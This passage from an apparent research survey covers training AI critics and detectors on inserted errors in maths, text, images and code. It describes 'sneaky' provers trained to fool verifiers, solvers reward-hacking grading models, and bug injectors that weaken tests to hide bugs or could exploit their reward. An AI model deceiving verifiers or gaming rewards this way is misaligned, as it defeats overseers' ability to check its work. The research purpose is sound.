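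Yang and colleagues also changed the reward so that the generator could not profit from errors that were impossible to find. The detector judges each invented claim ten times. If it catches the error in a share c of those attempts, the generator earns

1 − c if c is above 0, and 0 if c is 0

An error caught twice in ten attempts therefore earns 0.8, one caught nine times earns 0.1, and one never caught earns nothing. In the mathematics contest, an error that no critic could find would have earned the full +1.

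This reward still needs a check that the error is real, because true statements also tend to escape detection. When the team removed its checks, the generator learned to write true answers, and none of ten sampled outputs contained a false or unsupported claim, compared with nine of ten with the checks in place.

A weak opponent also limited progress in a game that inserted criticisms instead of errors. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model solved a problem, read a critique of its answer, and then decided whether to revise it. The critique described an invented error if the answer was right, and was meant to point out the real error if it was wrong. The first round improved the model's mathematics only a little, which the team attributes to unconvincing false critiques, and the second round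 helped more.

That game trained a model to resist hallucinated errors, and the model also became better at finding natural ones. In a test where GPT-4o had identified the incorrect steps, the trained model's accuracy rose from 55.4% to 67.5% on the harder problems and from 64.4% to 69.3% on grade-school ones.

### What the inserted errors added

Chen and colleagues' critic learned from human-labelled natural errors before the contest, which is the main caveat about their result. On ProcessBench, that first stage raised the critic's score by 8.0 points and the contest added 6.9. On PRM800K, the gains were 18.2 and 4.8 points, respectively. The inserter had also learned from natural errors. The experiment therefore shows what inserted errors can add to natural ones, but it didn't test inserted errors alone.

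Even the added benefit has another possible explanation, because the contest also gave the critic its first reinforcement learning and new correct steps from other solvers. Training a second critic the same way on more of PRM800K's natural errors would have shown whether the inserted errors mattered. Yang and colleagues did include a similar comparison for text, in which reinforcement learning on human-labelled errors brought a detector's average F1 from 67.4 to 70.1, while self-play brought it to 74.3 after three rounds.

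Juneja and colleagues came closer to testing inserted errors alone. Their generator altered steps in worked solutions from a mathematics dataset, and a second model learned to classify steps as right or wrong without anyone labelling errors for it. On part of the PRM800K test set, this second model had higher accuracy, precision and recall than the other models they tested.

The model could have learned to recognise machine-written text instead of errors, because the correct steps in its training data came from the dataset's reference solutions and the wrong ones from a language model. But a model that relied on this shortcut would have done badly on PRM800K, where language models wrote all the steps. The result is decent evidence that training only on inserted errors can transfer to natural ones.

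The researchers checked the inserted errors by comparing each altered step with the original, using algebra software and numerical tests where possible. An error could count even if it did not change the final answer. The trained model rejected the invalid cancellation at x = 1, while another model trained using final answers accepted it. However, a program that compares a step with only one reference may mistake a different but valid step for an error.

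The generator's errors became subtler during training. One problem asks for the probability of getting a 2 on the second roll of a die whose faces change after the first roll. Early on, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it correctly found a probability of 1/3 after an odd first roll and 1/6 after an even one, but averaged the two with equal weight and got 1/4. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the right answer is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/6, or 2/9.

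Some errors remained rare. The trained model accepted a solution that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose signs do not alternate with every term. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator had difficulty producing mistakes about when a theorem applies.

Their claims about helping solvers are less well supported. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best rival trained model, but averaging their published scores for the individual benchmarks gives a gain of about 2.3 points.

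*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* reports much weaker transfer from inserted errors alone. Training on errors in symbolic logic raised a model's average F1 on ProcessBench from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. ProcessBench differs from the training data in subject as well as in having natural errors, so the low score does not show that insertion was the problem.

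### Sneaky provers

A year before the Self-Play Critic, OpenAI had trained a model to write entire solutions that were wrong but convincing. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used grade-school problems with known answers. They prompted one model, the prover, to be either helpful or sneaky, and a smaller model, the verifier, scored its solutions. The prover earned a reward when the verifier accepted its solution, provided the solution was correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role.

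Their main goal was to make correct solutions easier for people to check, and the verifier gave a score with no explanation. A wrong final answer shows that a solution contains an error but not where, so these solutions would be less convenient for training a critic than solutions with one altered step. Checking the final answer also misses bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, as Chen and colleagues' filter does.

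The balance between the two models mattered here too. Training worked when the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with an equal amount, the verifier did not become harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they could not rule out badly chosen training settings. The Self-Play Critic's two models were also the same size, yet the critic pulled ahead of its opponent, which arguably had a harder job because it could alter only one step and had to get past the solver.

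Training worked less well in a version that prioritized the prover's assigned role over convincing the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

In the version that worked better, the sneaky prover's early solutions often had several obvious mistakes, while later ones could be correct except for one error, such as turning a sentence into the wrong equation. People with little time also judged the later solutions less accurately, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The team suggested that the sneaky prover could insert the errors used to train critics like CriticGPT. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) makes the sneaky role easier by giving the model the right answer, so it doesn't have to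 solve a problem before writing an incorrect solution.

More recent tests suggest that models which grade reasoning are still easy to fool. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models of this kind detected corrupted logic inconsistently and differed in which kinds of corruption they missed. When the team trained solvers on competition problems to maximize scores from such models, the solvers scored nearly perfectly but got fewer than 4% of the answers right. Stylistic changes accounted for 43% of the increase in their scores.

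## False details inserted into text and answers about images

Chen and colleagues could use a solver to check the errors inserted into mathematics, but most of what chatbots write, such as descriptions of photographs and summaries of news articles, allows no such check. Several teams have still inserted false details into this kind of text to train critics, or simpler detectors that mostly just flag unsupported statements.

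### Fake details in answers about images

*Critic-V* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) adapted OpenAI's tampering for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. GPT-4o inserted one to five fake details into a correct answer about an image. Three other vision-language models then listed the errors they found, and a formula scored the lists. The higher-scoring and lower-scoring lists became training data for the critic, so no person had to insert errors or rank critiques.

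One answer in the dataset, about a photograph of a market sign, originally said that a metal structure supports the sign, which also has a clock. GPT-4o changed the support to a giant golden octopus, made the clock display fortune-cookie messages, and added an automated voice that narrates facts about the market. It also added a warning about wild ponies to an answer about a speed limit. A vision-language model is much more likely to misread a number or miscount objects than to make errors like these. OpenAI's contractors had to find bugs that a critic would sometimes miss, but anyone looking at the picture would easily notice these details.

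### Scoring a critique with the Jaccard index

The main part of the score is the Jaccard index, which measures how much two sets overlap:

J = errors both inserted and reported / errors inserted, reported or both

Suppose the inserted errors in the market answer are the octopus, the messages and the voice. The critique that the team's formula preferred lists only those three, so its index is 3/3, or 1. The rejected critique lists the same three and two more details, the support being described as artistic and the clock showing the time and messages, so its index is 3/5, or 0.6.

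Unlike critique-bug inclusion, the Jaccard index penalises false reports. It equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the two metrics rank critiques of the same answer in the same order.

However, the result depends on what counts as one error. GPT-4o also made up the claim that the support is artistic. If that counts as a fourth inserted error, the rejected critique found all four errors and made one extra report, for an index of 4/5. The preferred critique found three of the four, for an index of 3/4, so the ranking reverses.

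The index also counts a report of any error already in the original answer as false. If a critique lists all three errors that GPT-4o inserted and one that was already there, its index falls from 1 to 3/4. The scoring therefore discourages the critic from reporting natural errors, the kind it is supposed to find in use.

Zhang and colleagues add 0.1 times GPT-4o's rating, from 0 to 10, of the critique's coverage, accuracy and clarity. This term can contribute up to 1 point, as much as the Jaccard index, although they describe it as secondary. It may correct some of the counting problems, but it also makes the training depend heavily on what GPT-4o rates as a good critique.

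### Training on pairs of critiques

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model that OpenAI used for CriticGPT. It adjusts the critic directly, using pairs of critiques, so that the better critique in each pair becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(β × [log(P(better) / P₀(better)) − log(P(worse) / P₀(worse))])

where P is the probability that the critic gives to a critique, P₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it, and β controls how far the critic moves from that starting model. This is the same loss as for CriticGPT's reward model, except that the change in a critique's log probability takes the place of its reward.

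At the start of training, P and P₀ are equal, so the expression in square brackets is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If the critic then becomes twice as likely to write the better critique and half as likely to write the worse one, the expression rises to log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39, at the team's β of 1. Applying σ gives 0.8, so the loss falls to about 0.22.

DPO is simpler and takes less compute than training with a reward model, but its loss uses only which critique scored higher, not by how much. A pair scoring 1.8 and 0.9 counts the same as a pair scoring 1.31 and 1.30, even though the second ranking could easily depend on how someone counted the errors. The critic also learns from critiques that other models wrote in advance, whereas CriticGPT learned from repeated scoring of its own critiques.

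### What Critic-V's tests measured

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, as a critic on 29,012 examples. They had other models answer questions about images, read the critic's list of weaknesses, and answer again. Accuracy improved in 23 of 24 comparisons across three answering models and eight benchmarks. The exception was Qwen2-VL-7B as the answering model on MMStar, where accuracy fell from 60.7% to 56.2%.

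On three of the benchmarks, the team also separated the effect of training the critic from the effects of asking for a second attempt and changing the prompt:

| Qwen2-VL-7B's final accuracy | MathVista | MMT-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 61.4% | 60.4% | 80.7% |
| With the special prompt only | 61.8% | 59.0% | 81.0% |
| With an untrained critic | 63.4% | 57.8% | 82.1% |
| With the trained critic | 73.2% | 62.0% | 82.8% |

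Training the critic clearly mattered on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about images. But these tests measure only the accuracy of the final answers, not how many natural errors the critic detected or how many of its objections were correct. The answering models' mistakes were natural, so the gains are indirect evidence that the critic helped with natural errors. The critic could also have helped by supplying the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the critique states that the capital of Oregon is Salem, which is useful but requires only that the critic can answer the question itself. The fall on MMStar suggests that critiques can also lead a model to abandon correct answers.

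*ViCrit* (2025) inserts false visual details into paragraph-long captions and uses reinforcement learning to train vision-language models to locate the exact words. A program can check the location, so the reward does not depend on another model's rating or on how someone divides up a critique. Models trained this way improved on a range of vision benchmarks, but the aim was to improve their visual perception rather than to produce a critic.

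### Swapped names in summaries

Researchers working on text had already compared inserted and natural errors directly. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) studied detectors that judge whether a news article supports its summary.

Goyal and Durrett inserted some errors by applying rules, such as swapping a name or number, or adding "not". For others, they took the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model, assuming it would probably contain a mistake.

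The detectors were more than 90% accurate on new inserted errors. On errors that summarisation models had made by themselves, the results depended on the dataset. Guessing would score 50%:

| Training data | Natural errors, CNN/Daily Mail | Natural errors, XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, best detector | 76.7% | 54.2% |
| 2,000 XSum summaries labelled by people | 55.9% | 78.7% |

Inserted errors were almost useless on XSum, where each summary is a single sentence that combines information from all over a BBC article. About 60% of the errors in XSum summaries added something the article did not contain, whereas the insertion rules mostly rearranged or altered existing details. On CNN/Daily Mail, errors usually came from compressing or merging sentences. In one summary, two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were actually in hospital after a trip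 there.

The second row of the table shows that training a detector on natural errors from XSum did not prepare it for natural errors from CNN/Daily Mail either. A change in the kind of summary can therefore be as damaging as the change from inserted to natural errors.

### Letting language models insert the falsehoods

A language model can insert a wider range of errors than fixed rules can. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT and GPT-4 insert six types of error, including wrong names, invented things and unverifiable claims. They started from Wikipedia passages, mostly rewritten in other styles, and produced about 35,000 training examples. Their detector, FAVA, reads a text alongside retrieved Wikipedia passages, marks the errors and suggests corrections.

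They tested FAVA on 902 passages written by ChatGPT and Llama 2, in which people had marked the natural errors. Its F1 for detecting whether a sentence contained an error was 79.6 on ChatGPT's text and 80.3 on Llama 2's. On the same task, ChatGPT scored 64.8 and 72.8 with retrieved passages, and GPT-4 scored 60.8 and 74.2 without them. The team could not afford to give GPT-4 retrieved passages, so that comparison favours FAVA.

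Training transferred much better here than on XSum, even though the mix of training errors was unrealistic. The six types were about equally common in training, while wrong names and similar details made up 48.3% of the natural errors. FAVA did worse when it also had to identify the type of error, with an average F1 of about 48, and it had particular trouble with invented and unverifiable claims. Five retrieved passages are often too few to show that something doesn't exist.

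### Removing traces of the inserter

If people write the true examples and a language model writes the false ones, a detector can learn to recognise the model's style. Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, tried to prevent this in customer-style conversations. They had a language model summarise the style of the real answers, including length and tone, and then used another prompt to generate false answers in that style. A model acting as judge selected the most plausible.

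Detectors had an average F1 of 0.938 on false answers from the model that had written their training data. The average fell to 0.846 on answers from other models, or to 0.878 when the training data came from a mixture of models. Across different conversation tasks, the average was 0.867. The benefit of matching the style was less clear, because detectors trained without it scored lower across tasks, at 0.824, but higher across models, at 0.867.

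The detectors also struggled with some types of error that they had not trained on. When the training data for one dataset left out answers that confused one person or thing with another, F1 on that type fell from 0.858 to 0.451. None of these figures measures transfer to natural errors, because Xie and colleagues had requested every false answer in their tests. They caution that performance in real use may differ.

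In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024) dealt with style more directly by having GPT-4 rewrite each chatbot response twice, once to make it faithful to its source and once to make it false. Since GPT-4 wrote both versions, a detector could not use GPT-4's style to identify the false one. They also let GPT-4 choose the type of error.

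Their small detector, trained on GPT-4's inserted errors, had an F1 of 0.762 on natural chatbot responses that people had labelled. It scored 0.702 and 0.625 when trained on two older sets of inserted errors. It did better when the inserted errors more closely resembled natural ones. Adding an attribute to something accounted for 54% of the natural errors, 53% of GPT-4's, and 44% and 16% of those in the older sets. But three datasets that also differ in other ways are weak evidence for a general rule. On a harder test with three categories, the detector trained on GPT-4's errors scored only 0.473. The team warned that falsehoods written on request may still differ from unintentional ones.

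*Lost in Speech* (2026) measured how much a detector can rely on style. In its training data, people had written all the true articles and a language model had written all the false ones. One detector flagged 35.2% of true Russian articles in their original form and 100% after a rewrite that changed the style but kept every fact. Another flagged 58.6% of the rewritten articles and 89.3% of false ones, so it was also responding to the content. Both still did well on real articles by people, which shows that a detector can learn to rely on style and also learn something useful.

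### No test to run

Text can't be tested by running it, as code can, so the person or model inserting an error may not notice that the new statement is true or that the original was already false. One of FAVA's error types covers claims such as that the footballer Lionel Messi enjoys singing to his family, which nobody outside the family can disprove.

To make checking possible, most teams compare a statement with a fixed source, such as an article, and count it as an error if the source does not support it. This changes what the detector learns, because even a true statement counts as an error if the source leaves it out.

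The labels can still be badly wrong. When Zhang, Gangal and colleagues checked 100 responses by hand, they found that only 51 of GPT-4's supposedly faithful versions were faithful, compared with 41 of the originals. The labels on the false versions were more reliable, with only five wrong, apparently because making a statement false is easier than making sure that everything in a response is true.

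The XSum detectors had the same problem. Their training treated the reference summaries as correct, but Goyal and Durrett cite an estimate that 75% of those summaries contain errors. A detector trained on them would have learned to accept many unsupported claims, which may partly explain why it did little better than guessing. Mishra and colleagues report that even their trained annotators agreed on whether a sentence contained an error only 75.1% of the time.

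### Natural errors in peer reviews

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of tests for these detectors, concludes that good results on inserted errors do not necessarily carry over to natural ones. It also describes an intermediate approach, in which researchers withhold information that a model needs and let it make its own mistakes. These errors are more realistic, but someone then has to find them. *HAD* (2025), which trained detectors on 11 categories of inserted error, describes the same tradeoff between realism and the cost of labelling.

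The strongest recent test, *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to alter sentences in human-written reviews of scientific papers so that they would misdescribe the paper, for example by changing a number or overstating a result. A second check rejected alterations that meant the same as the original, but it did not establish that the paper contradicted the remaining ones. For example, if a reviewer complains that one experiment is missing and the model names a different experiment, the new complaint may also be true.

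For the test, two experts read 1,161 real reviews from the NeurIPS 2024 conference alongside the papers, without seeing any detector's output. They found 20 reviews with such errors. The detectors had trained only on altered reviews from another conference:

| Detector | Real errors found | Sound reviews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 of 20 | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on inserted errors | 16 of 20 | 23.1% |
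| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 of 20 | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on inserted errors | 20 of 20 | 22.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted only | 17 of 20 | 0.3% |

Training on inserted errors transferred. Both Qwen models raised fewer false alarms without missing more errors, so they had not simply become less willing to flag errors. Finding one or two more errors could be chance, but the larger model also wrongly flagged about 85 fewer reviews.

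Training helped much less on real reviews than on reviews with inserted errors. On altered NeurIPS reviews, it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 63% to 86%. On the real reviews, the average of the model's accuracy on sound and faulty reviews rose from about 83% to 89%. Much of the difference arose because the untrained model already caught 95% of the real errors, compared with 61% of the inserted ones, although the experts may have missed the subtlest real errors.

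Real errors were rare, as in the earlier bug-detection tests. The trained Qwen3-32B flagged 272 reviews to find 20 errors, a precision of about 7%. Claude Opus 4.7, a strong general model with no special training on inserted errors, missed three errors but raised only about three false alarms, a precision of roughly 85%. Its reports were therefore far more useful to anyone who has to read them. Lin and colleagues suggest using the trained detector as a first screen and having a person or a stronger model check what it flags. That could save money if the smaller model is cheap enough to run.

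They also ran their detector on 13,803 real reviews and checked 200 of the passages it flagged, of which only 11 were confirmed errors. Some false alarms came from reviewers quoting exaggerated claims in the papers. The detector correctly identified these claims as unsupported but attributed them to the reviewers.

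## Bugs made by coding agents on purpose and by accident

The critics and detectors described so far learned mostly from errors that a person, a program or a model inserted on request. Software projects are another source of errors, because many have automated tests. A coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) sometimes breaks one of these tests by accident while working on a task. The resulting error is natural, but nobody has recorded what it is.

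In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared bugs a coding agent made by accident with bugs the same agent inserted deliberately. They used the bugs to train models that repair code, not models that write critiques, so their results apply to critics only indirectly.

### The same agent with different instructions

Sonwane and colleagues ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 on 128 Python projects. In a method they called BugInstruct, they told the agent to insert a subtle bug that would make at least one existing test fail. They also told the agent to choose a bug that a programmer could diagnose only by running the code in a debugger, and to leave no comments that gave it away.

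The FeatAdd method produces accidental bugs by asking the agent to choose a new feature and add it without breaking anything. The feature must involve related changes in at least two files. The instructions do not mention bugs.

With both methods, the team counted the result as a bug if at least one of the project's existing tests failed after the agent had finished. A language model then read the output of the failed tests and wrote a bug report like those that users post on GitHub.

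In the earlier booking program, for example, an agent might drop the `max` while rewriting `merge` to add a ten-minute cleaning gap between bookings. A test with one booking inside another would fail, and the report would describe a room that looks free when it is taken.

### Type, size and difficulty

Sonwane and colleagues had a language model sort the bugs into ten types. Most BugInstruct bugs involved corrupted shared data or wrongly copied data. FeatAdd bugs were spread more evenly, much like those in SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, two collections taken from the histories of real projects. Most bugs in SWE-smith, an earlier collection made partly by fixed rules, were logic errors.

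BugInstruct's lack of variety may be due more to the prompt than to inserting bugs on purpose. Nearly all the examples in the prompt involve shared data or data that changes unexpectedly, and the agent mostly produced bugs of these types.

The bugs also differed in size and in how often models could repair them:

| Source of bugs | Average patch | Files changed | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
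|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real issues) | 394 tokens | 1.2 | 66.9% | 65.7% | 29.3% |
| R2E-Gym (reversed human changes) | 353 tokens | 2.6 | 63.5% | 68.7% | 32.8% |
| SWE-smith | 598 tokens | 1.2 | 65.9% | 77.5% | 29.4% |
| BugInstruct | 435 tokens | 1.3 | 54.6% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| FeatAdd | 4,376 tokens | 4.2 | 41.4% | 53.4% | 18.5% |

The accidental bugs were the hardest for the two stronger models, though GPT-4o had more trouble with the inserted ones. The patches for the accidental bugs are the least realistic in size, about eleven times as large as those for the real issues. But each patch contains an entire feature, and about half of its lines are documentation, so the bug itself may be small.

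### When a failed test isn't a bug

A test can also fail because it is out of date. In one of the published FeatAdd examples, the agent evidently added a new category to Faker, a library that generates fake names and addresses. An existing test failed because it compared the library's categories with a fixed list, which a programmer adding the same feature would have updated. The bug report treats the new category as an error.

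In another example, the failed test printed a message with congratulations for improving a colour contrast and a request to update the stored values. The model that sorted the bugs classed this bug as an error in copying or altering data, so the comparison of bug types is also somewhat doubtful.

The nine published examples are too few to show how common such cases are. Some of FeatAdd's difficulty may come from harmless features, which a model can "repair" only by guessing that it should remove them. Such cases would do more damage in a critic's training data, where they would teach the critic to report hallucinated bugs.

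### Training models to repair the bugs

Sonwane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 attempt to repair the bugs, kept the successful attempts, and trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to imitate them. The model first learned from 5,621 repairs of R2E-Gym and SWE-smith bugs. The team then trained separate copies on about 1,200 further repairs from each source and tested them on the 500 real GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified. The scores are averages over three runs:

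| Training | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 25.0% |
| First 5,621 repairs | 49.9% |
| With 1,200 more from BugInstruct | 49.9% |
| With 1,200 more from SWE-smith | 50.5% |
| With 1,200 more from R2E-Gym | 50.7% |
| With 1,200 more from FeatAdd | 51.9% |

The accidental bugs helped most and the same agent's deliberate bugs did not help, but the differences are small. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the standard error of a comparison on this benchmark at around two points, although averaging three runs should reduce it somewhat. With the smaller Qwen3-14B, the additional FeatAdd repairs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%.

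With reinforcement learning instead of imitation on FeatAdd bugs, the larger model reached 52.4% and the smaller one 42.2%. The best versions were trained on all the sources except BugInstruct and reached 54.6% and 45.3%, but those scores can't be credited to the accidental bugs alone. Overall, this is weak evidence that accidental bugs are better than inserted ones for teaching repair.

### Repairing a bug and noticing one

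A repair model starts with a bug report, whereas a critic must first determine whether there is a bug at all. Training only on programs that supposedly contain a bug cannot teach a critic when to report none, and BugPilot's scores don't measure false alarms. Some of the repair skill may still carry over, since both tasks can require tracing a symptom through several files to its cause.

Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, measured how large the gap between the two abilities can be. They collected 212 cases in which a change to an open-source project introduced a defect that someone later fixed, typically after about three months. In one case, a programmer changed the testing tool Pytest to recognise a virtual environment by a file that the package manager conda does not create. Users reported the problem 23 days later.

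Eleven models then had to make the original changes themselves. On average, they completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% while also avoiding the later defect. When Patel and colleagues told them about the defect, the models succeeded 91.2% of the time. Popular sets of instructions for reviewing code did not make the models better at anticipating the defects.

These agents were writing code rather than reviewing someone else's, and a dedicated reviewer may notice more. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best review agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before accepting a change and 64.2% of those they had discovered only afterward.

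### Deleting code and failing to restore it

Wei and colleagues trained a single 32-billion-parameter model to insert bugs and to repair them. As the injector, it receives a project and works out how to run the tests. It then either removes substantial pieces of code or undoes selected changes from the project's history, while making sure the program still runs. It also deletes or weakens some tests to hide the bug. As the solver, the model is given the missing tests and has to make them pass, without a description of the bug in words.

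Before the solver sees a bug, a program checks that the tests passed before the bug was inserted and that some fail afterwards. It also restores each changed file separately. If restoring a file doesn't make any failed test pass, the program rejects the whole bug, because that file may not be part of the bug.

The injector's reward depends on s, the share of eight repair attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails the checks
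- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8 × s otherwise

A bug that the solver repairs once in eight attempts therefore earns about 0.78, and one that it repairs four times earns 0.1. The injector should not aim for the hardest bugs, though, because a bug that defeats all eight attempts loses 0.8. If the solver repairs a bug with probability p on each attempt, the expected reward is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

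which is highest when p is about 0.26. Wei and colleagues put the best value at around 0.2. The reward thus favours bugs that are difficult but clearly solvable.

This design made little difference, as the model did almost as well when the team gave every valid bug the same reward. Wei and colleagues suspect that eight attempts give too noisy a measure of difficulty for the injector to learn from. In the mathematics contest described earlier, the critic got worse when its opponent was too weak, but here one model is both solver and injector, so it can use what it learns from solving when it injects bugs.

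The choice of bugs mattered more. When told only to insert a bug, the model tended to make one-line changes such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and training on these worked worst. Training on bugs made by removing code worked better, and mixing removals with reversed changes worked best. *SWE-Hub* (2026) likewise reports that trivial changes can pass every validity check and still teach a model little.

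Undoing a bug fix is also useful for training a critic. It restores a natural error, like those used in the second phase of the earlier detectors' training, and the fix shows what was wrong.

Wei and colleagues also reuse failed repairs, which they call higher-order bugs. Suppose the injector deletes `merge` from the booking program, and the solver writes a new version without the `max`. The test with nested bookings fails, and the solver's version becomes another bug for it to repair. The missing `max` is a natural error, but the solver made it only because the injector had deleted `merge`. The team stops after one failed repair to avoid near-duplicates.

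During training, the model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout, it also outscored a model trained on issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. Both benchmarks consist of real software problems, so training on self-made bugs transferred to repairing natural ones. The paper's ablations don't isolate the effect of the higher-order bugs, and the solver, like BugPilot's models, was always told there was something to repair.

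The method may stop working if the injector is very capable. Wei and colleagues point out that such an injector could hide code that fails at random with the probability that maximizes its reward, and the solver would learn nothing from it.

### Errors inserted into successful runs

In *CORRECT*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into runs in which several agents cooperate on a task. They want to find the decisive error in a failed run, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Annotators for an earlier dataset, Who&When, spent more than 30 hours on fewer than 200 failed runs and often disagreed.

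Yu and colleagues used those annotated failures as patterns. They paired each successful run with the most similar failed one. GPT-5 then decided where the same kind of error could plausibly occur and how to adapt it, and rewrote that step in the agent's own style. This produced more than 2,000 runs, each with a recorded error, on tasks ranging from mathematics to answering questions from several documents.

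An inserted error isn't necessarily decisive just because its location is recorded. Yu and colleagues compare results for inserted errors that changed the final answer and those that did not. If the run still reached the right answer, the error does not meet their own definition of decisive, and the filter in the mathematics contest would have removed it.

Annotators judged an equal mixture of real and altered runs to test whether the altered ones looked realistic. They took 47.1% of the altered runs for real and recognised only 42.3% of the real runs as real, so they were right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. But the paper reports that every annotator took 52.9% of the altered runs for real, which is impossible if the overall figure was 47.1%. The stated number of annotators also changes from four to five.

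Even a sound version of this test would not rule out traces that only a model can detect. The same caution applies to *WitnessGym* (2026), where bugs inserted into real projects were hard to tell from historical ones in blinded comparisons.

Some earlier inserted bugs would have failed such a test. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) describes bugs that GPT-4 wrote and marked with the comment "Here is the bug". To get more realistic bugs, the researchers trained a model on pairs of similar programs that people had submitted to programming problems, one accepted and one rejected.

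Yu and colleagues' detector is a general model that reads short summaries of similar past failures before it examines a new run. They did not train it on their inserted errors. On part of Who&When, reading these summaries raised GPT-5's success at naming the exact step where a run went wrong from 8.6% to 17.2%. Past failures therefore help in finding new ones, but the experiment didn't test whether training on inserted errors transfers.

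### Working out what an accidental bug is

Before a critic can be trained on an accidental bug, someone has to work out a correct description of the bug, and any mistakes in that description become mistakes in the training data.

A failed test shows only a symptom, so a model working from it alone may misunderstand the problem. One of BugPilot's reports describes as a bug that a function cannot stack rows of three numbers on rows of four, but NumPy, the library the function imitates, doesn't allow that either. The successful repairs would be a better basis for critiques because they show which lines had to change.

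Another method compares a model's attempt with code that people have accepted. *Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write its own version of the changes in real pull requests. A model then compared each version with the code the project had adopted and turned the differences into review comments. This produced about 45,000 examples of model errors with comments attached, without anyone inserting a bug.

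However, code that differs from the adopted version is not necessarily wrong, and some comments are about matters such as naming. Training raised GPT-4o's score from 29.4% to 41.1% on a test made by the same process. The score mostly measures how many of the expected comments a review covers, so the increase shows that the reviewers learned to anticipate those comments. It is less clear how many more real bugs they found.

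Later bug fixes are a more reliable source. In *Introducing SWE-Check*, Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026) traced fixes back to the changes that had introduced the bugs, then trained a reviewer with reinforcement learning to find those bugs in the original changes. The fix and a written description served as the correct answer. In one example, a program held a lock while calling a function that might need the same lock, so the program could wait forever.

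The reward for each review was

½ × precision + recall

Early versions of the reviewer had flagged many harmless changes, so Feng and colleagues chose an overall target that favours precision:

1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The reward approximates how small improvements in precision and recall would affect that target. It gives recall the larger weight because recall was lower at the start. Judging by the weights, it must have been about a third of precision.

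Training closed an F1 gap of 0.09 between the reviewer and Claude Opus 4.6 on bugs from the same collection, but on bugs from the company's own code it narrowed the gap from 0.49 to 0.29. All these bugs were natural, so a reviewer can have trouble with unfamiliar projects even when its training contains no inserted errors.

Recovering bugs from their fixes takes work. To collect 2,457 bugs, *PROBE* (2026) had to identify the fixes, separate unrelated bugs, check that each bug was present in an earlier version, and merge duplicates. Bugs that nobody has fixed yet are left out, so a reviewer that correctly reports one gets a lower reward. Reviewing the code again doesn't solve this. In *CodeReviewBench* (2026), each new pass through the same 50 pull requests found real issues that earlier passes had missed.

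A stronger model can also write the description. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 comment on coding agents' work every few steps, and trained small critics to imitate its comments. They then had a model choose the best and worst of ten critiques and trained a critic on those pairs with DPO. With this critic's advice, six agents resolved 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points more of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

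The errors were natural and the critics were useful, but the training could only be as accurate as Claude's judgement. After the critic was trained to imitate Claude, another model judged 29% of a sample of the critic's comments both correct and specific, compared with 67% of Claude's.

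## Inserted and real errors compared as training data for one critic

A simple way to test whether inserted errors can replace natural ones is to train the same critic on each and compare the results. OpenAI ran a similar test with critics trained without tampered code, but it did not replace the inserted bugs with natural ones. The bug detectors trained in two phases were much weaker models. In June 2026, researchers made the comparison with a more recent language model and one narrow kind of error, misreading a table.

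### Wrong and missing table values

When a language model answers a question about a table, it may copy a value from the wrong place or skip a row. In one of the researchers' examples, a model was asked who won the most silver medals. The Soviet Union had 7 gold medals and 3 silver, but the model listed 7 as the country's silver count and answered "Soviet Union". The correct answer was Sweden, with 4. In another example, Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, had to count the first places in a table of 20 cycling results. It counted 16 instead of 17 because it skipped a row, and it skipped the same row each time it rechecked.

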